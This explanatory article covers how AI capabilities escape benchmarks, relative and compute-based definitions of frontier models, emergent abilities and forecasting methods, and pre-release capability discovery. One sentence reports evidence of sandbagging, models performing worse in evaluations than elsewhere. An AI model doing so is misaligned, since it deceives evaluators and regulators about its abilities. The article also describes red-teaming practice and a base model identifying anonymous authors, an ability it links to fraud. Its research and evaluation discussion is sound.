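# Finding AI capabilities that no benchmark measures, and defining the frontier by capability instead of size

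## What an unbenchmarked capability is, and what "frontier" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. An unbenchmarked capability is something a model can do that no accepted benchmark measures, either because nobody has written a suitable one or because the existing ones are no longer informative. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have such capabilities fairly often. This inconveniences researchers, but it is a bigger problem for lawmakers, who have begun to write special rules for "frontier" models, roughly the most capable ones of their time, because identifying those models by capability requires knowing what they can do.

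### Abilities nobody listed

A programmer who writes a payroll program knows beforehand what it is for, but a general-purpose model is developed differently. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. The model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths so that it would have done slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the developer refines the model in post-training, using example answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

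Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word, which rewards any skill that improves its predictions. A model that can add, for example, is better at predicting the last line of a worked sum. Training rewards many other skills in the same way, even though it doesn't specify tasks such as translating a contract or finding a bug in a spreadsheet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says developers struggle to foresee a model's behaviour partly because next-word prediction overlaps only partly with the helpful product they want. Developers therefore train the model and then find out what it can do.

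The list gets longer once someone connects the model to other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters. A harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, can let the model finish tasks it could never finish alone. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record participants' view that so many combinations are possible that outcomes are hard to anticipate before release.

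### Capability, tendency and kinds of test

"Capability" here means what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it competently. The technical literature often uses "propensity" for what a model tends to do unprompted. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent email but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes the two. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists offensive cyber skill as a capability, and unreliable performance and lawlessness as propensities.

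Capabilities and tendencies need different evidence. A single genuine success shows that a capability exists, though not that it is dependable. A tendency is a rate, so estimating it takes many ordinary interactions. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Performance depends so much on the particular examples and prompt that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. Tendencies can also change while benchmark scores barely move. The report describes a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models' rate of errors, such as unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

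An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model, and a benchmark is only one kind. In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave. In an expert trial, skilled people attempt a task with and without the model, and the difference in their performance is the model's "uplift". Uplift can be negative. In one trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex coding tasks with AI help but believed it had sped them up. Field studies follow a system in the setting where people use it.

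NIST (2025), the US standards agency, combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot programme named ARIA. Przybocki, a NIST official, explained in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can bring out effects "that are not known ahead of time". Benchmarks are weak at this because their makers choose the tasks in advance and so mostly measure abilities they already had in mind. However, benchmarks are cheap to repeat and make comparison easy.

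Even for benchmarks, agreed methods are recent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST asked for comments on draft guidance and wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI-testing bodies, left red-teaming and tests of agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) out of its own best-practice document. Many of the document's recommendations carry over to agents, but testing agents raises extra problems, such as how to build the harness and seal off the environment in which the agent acts.

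### How a capability goes unmeasured

In the simplest case, a capability is unbenchmarked because no test for it exists. Benchmarks of economically valuable work and of real remote jobs, for example, are recent, and people were giving models such work well before there was a common test for it. These gaps are hard to find because there is no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities to compare existing benchmarks against.

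In other cases a test exists but everyone passes it. If every pupil gets 20 out of 20 in spelling, the teacher cannot say who spells best, or whether the best speller has improved since last term. Benchmark researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned it into arithmetic. They took the scores of the top five models on a benchmark and divided the gap between the best ($s_1$) and the fifth ($s_5$) by the noise one would expect in such a gap:

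$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad SE_\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of questions, which keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. An $S$ near 1 means that the differences between the leading models are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. Then $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 20, the expected noise is about 7.8 percentage points, and $S$ is 0.86, which falls in the band that the paper labels "high".

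By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied showed saturation. The exact share deserves some caution because it depends heavily on shrinking the question count. If all 400 questions in the example are counted, the noise drops to 1.7 points and $S$ to 0.05, which is "low". When Akhtar and colleagues made that change across their whole set, the ranking of benchmarks barely moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the number of benchmarks classed as saturated. The definition also requires that scores sit near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Five models clustered at 30% are a case of "stagnation", and a new kind of model may well spread the scores out again.

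The most misleading case is a test that still separates models but fails to draw out the ability it is meant to measure. People can mistake a low score for a lack of ability, whereas with no test they would at least know that they hadn't measured it. For example, general-purpose models became sharply better at adding large numbers once researchers told them to work step by step. A tester who had asked only for the answer would have recorded an inability. Researchers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". There is also experimental evidence of models performing worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

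### From noticed to saturated

A capability usually gets a benchmark after a user or researcher notices a model doing something unexpected. Others then try to confirm the ability by repeating the result and ruling out luck, hidden human help and contamination (the presence of the test's questions or answers in the training data, so that the model may only be remembering them). If they confirm the ability, someone writes a set of tasks to test it and scores several models on them.

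A test becomes standard when developers who had no part in writing it routinely report its results, and few tests get there quickly. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks across 61 reports by large developers, and counted a benchmark as being in sustained use only if it appeared in at least five reports. HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021, was among the standard tests that had saturated by 2024. It could no longer measure programming ability beyond the level it tested, so researchers had to write a harder test.

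Not every ability follows this order. Some are never documented beyond anecdotes, and researchers sometimes write a test before any model can pass it. Saturation is also not always a problem, since a saturated score on a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task.

### Two things called "size"

People who call a model "large" may mean its parameter count or its training compute. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the network, mostly connection strengths set during training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

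For the transformer, the network design behind most current models, a common rule of thumb connects them:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of word-pieces in the training text. In designs that switch on only part of the network for each word-piece, $N$ counts only the active parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word-pieces takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 2 trillion word-pieces takes the same amount of compute, even though the model has five times as many parameters.

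Both quantities have tended to rise with ability, but neither measures it. OpenAI likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. Many recent gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. The training total leaves out the compute used while answering.

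### What "frontier" means

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, of which Google's *Frontier Model Forum* is one copy, defined frontier models as large, versatile machine-learning systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition covers no existing model, since none can exceed the best existing one. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) took it to mean models still in development. But the Forum also restricted membership to organisations that develop *and deploy* frontier models, so the founders presumably meant something looser.

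*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to its November meeting at Bletchley Park, defines frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The words "match or" bring today's leading models into the definition. The definition doesn't specify how far down the ranking "most advanced" reaches, or whether a model counts if it matches the leaders at programming but trails them at everything else. The government said that work to identify where the frontier currently lay was still under way. Its companion text, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, added that frontier systems need not be language models.

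The Forum has since changed its wording. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on a range of conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore trail the current leader and still count until a better model has been in wide use for a year. The Forum intends this because it wants a broader membership.

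All these definitions are relative, so a model can be frontier one year and not the next without changing. The alternative is a fixed threshold, which laws so far have mostly based on training compute: $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU and $10^{26}$ in California and New York. A developer can calculate training compute without testing the model, but the threshold does not change as models advance. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, whereas at least 30 models had already crossed the EU's threshold by June 2025.

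The EU's AI Act contains both ideas. It ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and then presumes such risk above a fixed amount of compute. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice pointed this out in a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They had assumed that the obligations would fall on about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the compute threshold might soon become unsuitable.

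A relative definition tracks ability more closely, but only as well as the available tests measure it. A model that is middling on every standard benchmark but unusually good at planning laboratory work, a skill nobody tests, would score nowhere near the frontier. Where benchmarks have saturated, the leading models' scores differ by less than the noise, so it is unclear which model outperforms the others. Where testers elicit a model's abilities poorly, it ranks too low, and its developer may escape obligations it ought to have. A compute threshold avoids these errors because it doesn't measure ability, but for the same reason it misses a dangerous model trained with little compute.

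Rules that apply before release are also hard to follow because the developer may have to decide on precautions before there is a finished model to test. Someone then has to forecast what the model will be able to do, and the UK government described the capabilities of coming models as very difficult to predict, sometimes even for the people building them.

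## Predicting which capabilities a new model will have

Before training a large model, a developer can forecast fairly accurately how well it will predict text on average. Forecasting what the model will be able to do as a result is much harder. Researchers disagree about how much of this difficulty comes from the models and how much from the way people score them. Their forecasting methods work only for abilities that somebody already knows how to test.

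### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

Software splits training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ on the token that actually comes next:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

A probability of 0.5 on the right token costs 0.69 units, or "nats", and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. The average loss over a large body of text falls very regularly as developers scale models up. A common formula for this regularity, known as a scaling law, is

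$$L(N, D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

where $N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. The constant $e$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, noted that curves of this kind had held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few cheap models, fit the constants and calculate the loss of a far more expensive one.

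However, the loss is an average over all the tokens in the text, so an important skill can barely affect it. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on long division, and learning long division cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00002 nats, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

Wei and colleagues collected cases in which success on a task did not follow the smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The score stays near chance as training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climbs steeply. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models needed about $10^{23}$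 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did substantially better.

One of their cases shows how a model's developers can draw the wrong conclusion when scores stay flat as models grow. Word in Context tests language understanding. When shown a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and it scored above chance.

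Techniques can also start to help only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ FLOP or more, so a researcher who tried it on small models would have had good reason to drop it. Wei and colleagues did not treat these thresholds as fixed, since better training data, for example, might produce an ability with less compute.

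### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) \approx p^{L}$$

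For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls a lot between the first two rows, but if we count only perfect answers, one model seems barely able to do the task and then another suddenly can. A small test exaggerates this effect. A model with a 0.1% success rate has about an 82% chance of getting nothing right on a 200-question test, so its graph would probably show zero even though it can sometimes do the task.

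Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance jumped. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, the collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many examples. Over 92% of the abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under two scoring rules: an exact match with the target text, and credit for putting the most probability on the correct option. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the second rule, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the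 truth.

The formula is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because token errors are not independent. In an addition problem, one wrong carry can make the next digit wrong too. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell among small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not let anyone predict where the scores would start to rise.

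Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits right goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure of interest may be inherently all-or-nothing in many practical and policy settings.

They are right about the consequences. A model that goes from 0.1% to 60% on a useful task has become useful, however gradually its per-token accuracy rose. But their reply gives less support to the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, because someone who tracks per-token accuracy can raise it to the tenth power and predict the jump.

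That calculation becomes less reliable as answers get longer. With 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 gives a success rate of 13%, and 0.99 gives 37%, so an error of one percentage point in the per-token forecast changes the predicted success rate by a factor of nearly three. The assumption that errors are independent is also less likely to hold on longer tasks, since a model that can run its own code may find and fix a mistake.

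Some jumps persist under smooth scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, during training. Accuracy, the probability on the correct option and the Brier score all improved abruptly once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also saw a jump under a smooth measure on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) argues that a network with too few layers cannot solve one constructed retrieval problem at all. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that every jump comes from scoring, though a single constructed problem cannot show how common such cases are.

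Part of the remaining disagreement is about the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether the term should still apply to an ability that jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily under a finer one. The definition matters less to a forecaster than whether some measurable quantity starts to change before the ability appears. One such quantity did in Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests, but on the multiple-choice exams the usual smooth measures also stayed flat.

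### Methods for predicting the jump

#### Using other models' scores

For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores from 77 openly available models instead of training their own. The models came from 21 families, each a series that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. The benchmarks included tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

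The scores were so strongly correlated that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% by itself. If $S_m$ stands for the three numbers of model $m$, the method predicts its success rate $Y_m$ on some other task with an S-shaped curve:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha), \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

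The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The second formula relates ability to training compute $C_m$. Its constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ by family because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Pooling families gives far more points for fitting the curve. A single family usually has three to five models, which makes it easy to mistake a steep but smooth curve for a jump.

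Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the curve to the 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the performance of the other 30. They tested this method on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. On the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the smaller models were already near perfect, so they made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its usual level. Their predictions had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from training compute alone.

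They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The curves predicted the newer models' results well. This is better evidence than the original split, because nobody could have tuned the method to models that were not yet out. They used the results of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would do as an agent, but that test was small, with two held-out models on one agent benchmark and one on the other.

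The main limitation is that the curve requires the new model's scores on other benchmarks. Before the model exists, a forecaster has to estimate those scores from compute, using constants from earlier models in the same family. A developer that changes its training recipe doesn't have those constants yet. The method also requires some models that do slightly better than chance on the target task, because if all of them score at chance, the curve has no slope to extend.

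#### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues designed their method for that harder case. They noticed that an ability shows up in weaker models after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, here on examples of the target task. With more examples, the ability shows up in even weaker models.

The procedure takes a series of saved copies, or checkpoints, from a single training run and fine-tunes each on various amounts of task data. It then fits a curve that stays flat until the loss $L$ falls below a turning point $E$ and rises in a straight line afterwards:

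$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate $E$.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA series and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then withheld the better checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, they could predict the turning point from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 for CoLA (grammar) and 1.9 for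 CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats can cover a large range of model sizes. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Llama 2 models almost never solved. They put the turning point about 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. They translated that into about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, since the Llama 2 series stops at 70 billion.

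Forecasting an ability only two to four times ahead in compute gives limited warning when one generation of models may use many times more compute than the last. Snell and colleagues contrast this range with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a real change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. They also warn that their method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

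#### The role of chance

Both methods rest on the assumption that scale or loss determines whether a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance can determine it. A number called the seed sets a training run's random initial connection strengths and the random order of its examples. For each of several small model sizes, they trained 200 models on addition problems with numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

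At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model per size, as is usual, can therefore get a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the seeds. The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, so the networks seem to need some minimum capacity.

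Repeating this with large models would cost far too much. Zhao and colleagues instead used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained the whole model 80 times, each with a different seed. When a tenth of the retraining data came from MMLU, one group of models scored near 0% on the exam and another scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored 25% or more when retrained on the same mixture.

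A score near 0% on a four-option exam means that the model isn't giving valid answers, since guessing would earn 25%. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues say that learning this format drives the jump on MMLU more generally. That makes MMLU weaker evidence that models gain knowledge suddenly, because part of the jump may come from learning how to answer exam questions.

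Retraining a small model after randomising two of its layers differs from training a large one from scratch, and the larger Qwen model learned the format reliably. Luck may therefore matter mostly near the point where an ability first becomes possible. A forecast for an ability near that point should be a probability, and a developer who can do only one full-scale run will see only one of the possible outcomes. Ruan and colleagues' method should average out some of this luck because it pools many models, but Snell and colleagues' method does not, because it relies on a single run for fitting.

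#### Newer work

Later papers have improved the methods for predicting capabilities but have not solved the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data mixture have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their architectures differ. But the curve from loss to ability "varies wildly across tasks", and on some tasks a lower loss does not improve the score. The finding also depends on keeping the data mixture fixed, and developers have good reason to change the mixture when they are trying to build a better model.

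*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that models can attain, rather than their average performance. One reason is that post-training can shift a model's scores a lot without changing pre-training compute. The best attainable performance is also more useful for safety, because a dangerous ability matters even if only the best-tuned model has it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops fixed formulas and gives its predictor richer inputs than compute or loss. It still describes predicting task performance reliably as a challenge, citing *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025).

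### No forecast without a test

Each of these methods predicts a score on a particular task. Ruan and colleagues need that score for dozens of existing models, and Snell and colleagues need a scoring rule and a few hundred worked examples for fine-tuning. Smoother scoring still requires a known right answer, because it measures how much probability the model puts on that answer.

So a developer can use these methods to predict when a model will solve APPS problems, but not to predict abilities that nobody has thought of. A drop in average loss shows that the model has become better at predicting text, but not which skills produced the improvement. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers probably did not know the full range of tasks that existing models could do from a few examples.

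Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so if three numbers describe most of the variation between models, they will often predict scores on a newly written test too. Ruan and colleagues found that scoring 10 to 20 well-chosen models can be enough to fit the new test's curve, so a first forecast takes little work once someone has the idea for a test. But the three numbers summarise only existing benchmarks. They would miss an ability that varies independently of those benchmarks, which is also the kind most likely to surprise people.

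### How accurate human forecasters have been

People can speculate about abilities that no test measures, but it is hard to say whether their forecasts are trustworthy. Checking a forecast usually requires a question with a definite outcome, which in practice often means a benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry and policy experts, and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The benchmark's makers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best model at the time solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. According to FRI's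 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The experts' forecast of 14% was too low, but it was tested on very few problems. GPT-5.2's score covers only one quarter of 2025, and a reader noted in a comment under FRI's post that the hard set for that quarter had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If the 15 are treated as a random sample of hard problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's success rate is about 12% to 62%, which just includes the experts' 14%.

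FRI notes that scores on later problem sets may be lower, but the forecasting question can no longer resolve below 33%, because it resolves to the best score so far. Using the best score makes high outcomes more likely when many models take small tests, and good forecasters should have allowed for that. But small samples can't explain the whole underestimate, because in 2025 FRI had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which all have far more questions.

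Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) checked the predictions of another group, which did better. The website AI Digest had recruited these 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The scores below are percentages except on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
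|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 | 40 | 40.7 |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was somewhat too high, and two were too low by 12 percentage points or more. Part of the forecasting was easier than it looks from the starting scores, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% by the time some people answered.

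These respondents expected fast progress in general, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. That half was no more accurate than those who expected such machines later. The respondents probably did better than FRI's experts more because of the questions than because they expected fast progress. Most of these benchmarks already had a rising trend to extend, whereas on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems the best models had solved one out of 15.

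The forecasters did worse on questions about effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of \$16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was \$30.4 billion. They also gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this alone doesn't prove poor judgement, but the forecasters' reasons help explain their estimate. OpenAI's criteria could be met either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that new kinds of threat were out of reach, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But they misjudged help for non-experts, even though the question described it.

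## Searching for capabilities before release

Forecasts cover only abilities that someone has already written a question about. Once a model exists, evaluators can look for other abilities by using it. People can explore the model freely and note what surprises them, specialists can probe it in their own fields, or a second model can invent tasks and test the first model on them.

| Procedure | Main cost | Coverage | Typical misses |
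|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended human exploration | Long hours of attentive use | Anything a user happens to try, including things with no right answer | Abilities outside the explorers' interests |
| Sessions with domain experts | Scarce specialists' time | A few fields in depth | Abilities in fields that the evaluator didn't think to include |
| Automated search | About 10 cents per proposed task in a 2025 experiment | Thousands of short tasks in many subjects | Long tasks, and abilities that the searching model can't imagine or grade |

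All three will probably miss behaviours so rare that they appear only when millions of people use the model.

### Open-ended human exploration

Most evaluations give a chat model specific tasks, and the model does only what each task asks. Advocates of long, unstructured observation compare it to Jane Goodall's work with chimpanzees. She lived near them for years and recorded what they did, which let her see behaviour that an experimenter might not have known to test for. Controlled experiments might eventually have found the same behaviour, but when AI models improve quickly, discovering a capability late is less useful.

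Some of the more striking finds come from base models, which have finished pre-training but have had no chat training, so they continue whatever text they receive. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, tried GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant, and it reportedly worked out who he was from his draft. A programmer gave the same model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it reportedly produced a link to her draft repository with her name in it. Users call this ability to identify an author from their writing "truesight".

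A test of a chat model could easily miss this capability. Developers train chat models not to make things up, which also discourages guesses from thin evidence, even when they would be right. The usual test format can also hide the capability, because the evaluator gives the model a question instead of a long piece of someone's writing to continue.

These stories are secondhand and leave out how often the model named the wrong person, but they are a good reason to run a test. Guessing an author's name isn't very dangerous in itself, but the same ability could help with fraud, which evaluators with limited time might reasonably test for before anything like this. Someone testing for phishing would probably check whether the model can build a fake website and write a convincing email. Unless they knew the ability existed, they wouldn't check whether the model can connect a person's anonymous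 account to their real name, which would give it another way to win that person's trust.

Human explorers have biases too. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming, notes that testers with open-ended instructions tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if they are rewarded for finding harms that are easy to identify. Their backgrounds also limit what they try. Hiring more testers is expensive and may not help much, since they may all find the same thing. The paper mentions rewarding testers for important discoveries as a remedy. This should work better if the evaluator pays only for discoveries that nobody else has reported.

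### Sessions with domain experts

Specialists can recognise abilities that other people would miss. If a model suggests an unusual way to purify a protein, most users can't tell whether the idea is clever, routine or wrong, but a biochemist often can. In a structured session, the evaluator gives each expert an area to cover, enough time for realistic problems, and a standard form for recording what the model did and how much help it needed. Unpublished problems from the expert's own work are especially useful because the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

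Such sessions are a form of red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of the harms a system might cause, but says that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Red-teamers divide up the work using taxonomies of risks. A taxonomy keeps the experts from all testing the same thing, but it covers only the risks the evaluator already expects. For example, an evaluator who invites only virologists and hackers will learn only about capabilities in those two fields. To find other capabilities, it makes sense to leave part of each session unstructured and to invite a few people from fields where nobody expects trouble.

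### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method, ACD, that automates the way people try out a new model. A "scientist" model invents tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can play both roles.

The scientist writes "task families", each a short Python program containing two related tasks, instructions for the subject, and a scoring rule. ACD keeps the families in an archive, which starts with trivial examples such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, the scientist receives the code of an earlier family that the subject solved, along with summaries of others, and proposes something different. ACD tries the new tasks on the subject and returns the results. The scientist then has up to five chances to correct mistakes or adjust the difficulty.

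The new family then goes through a novelty filter. Software converts its description into a list of numbers and uses it to find the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, compares the new family with these five, and the family is kept only if GPT-4o labels it "interestingly new". The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning step by step, and needs a success rate of at least 60% to pass. Ordinary code scores tasks that have a single right answer, and a judge based on GPT-4o scores stories, arguments and other open-ended work. Finally, software groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on the successes and failures in each group.

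Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models:

| Scientist | Subject | Families that passed the novelty filter | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B (a small model from Meta) | 1,395 | 27 |
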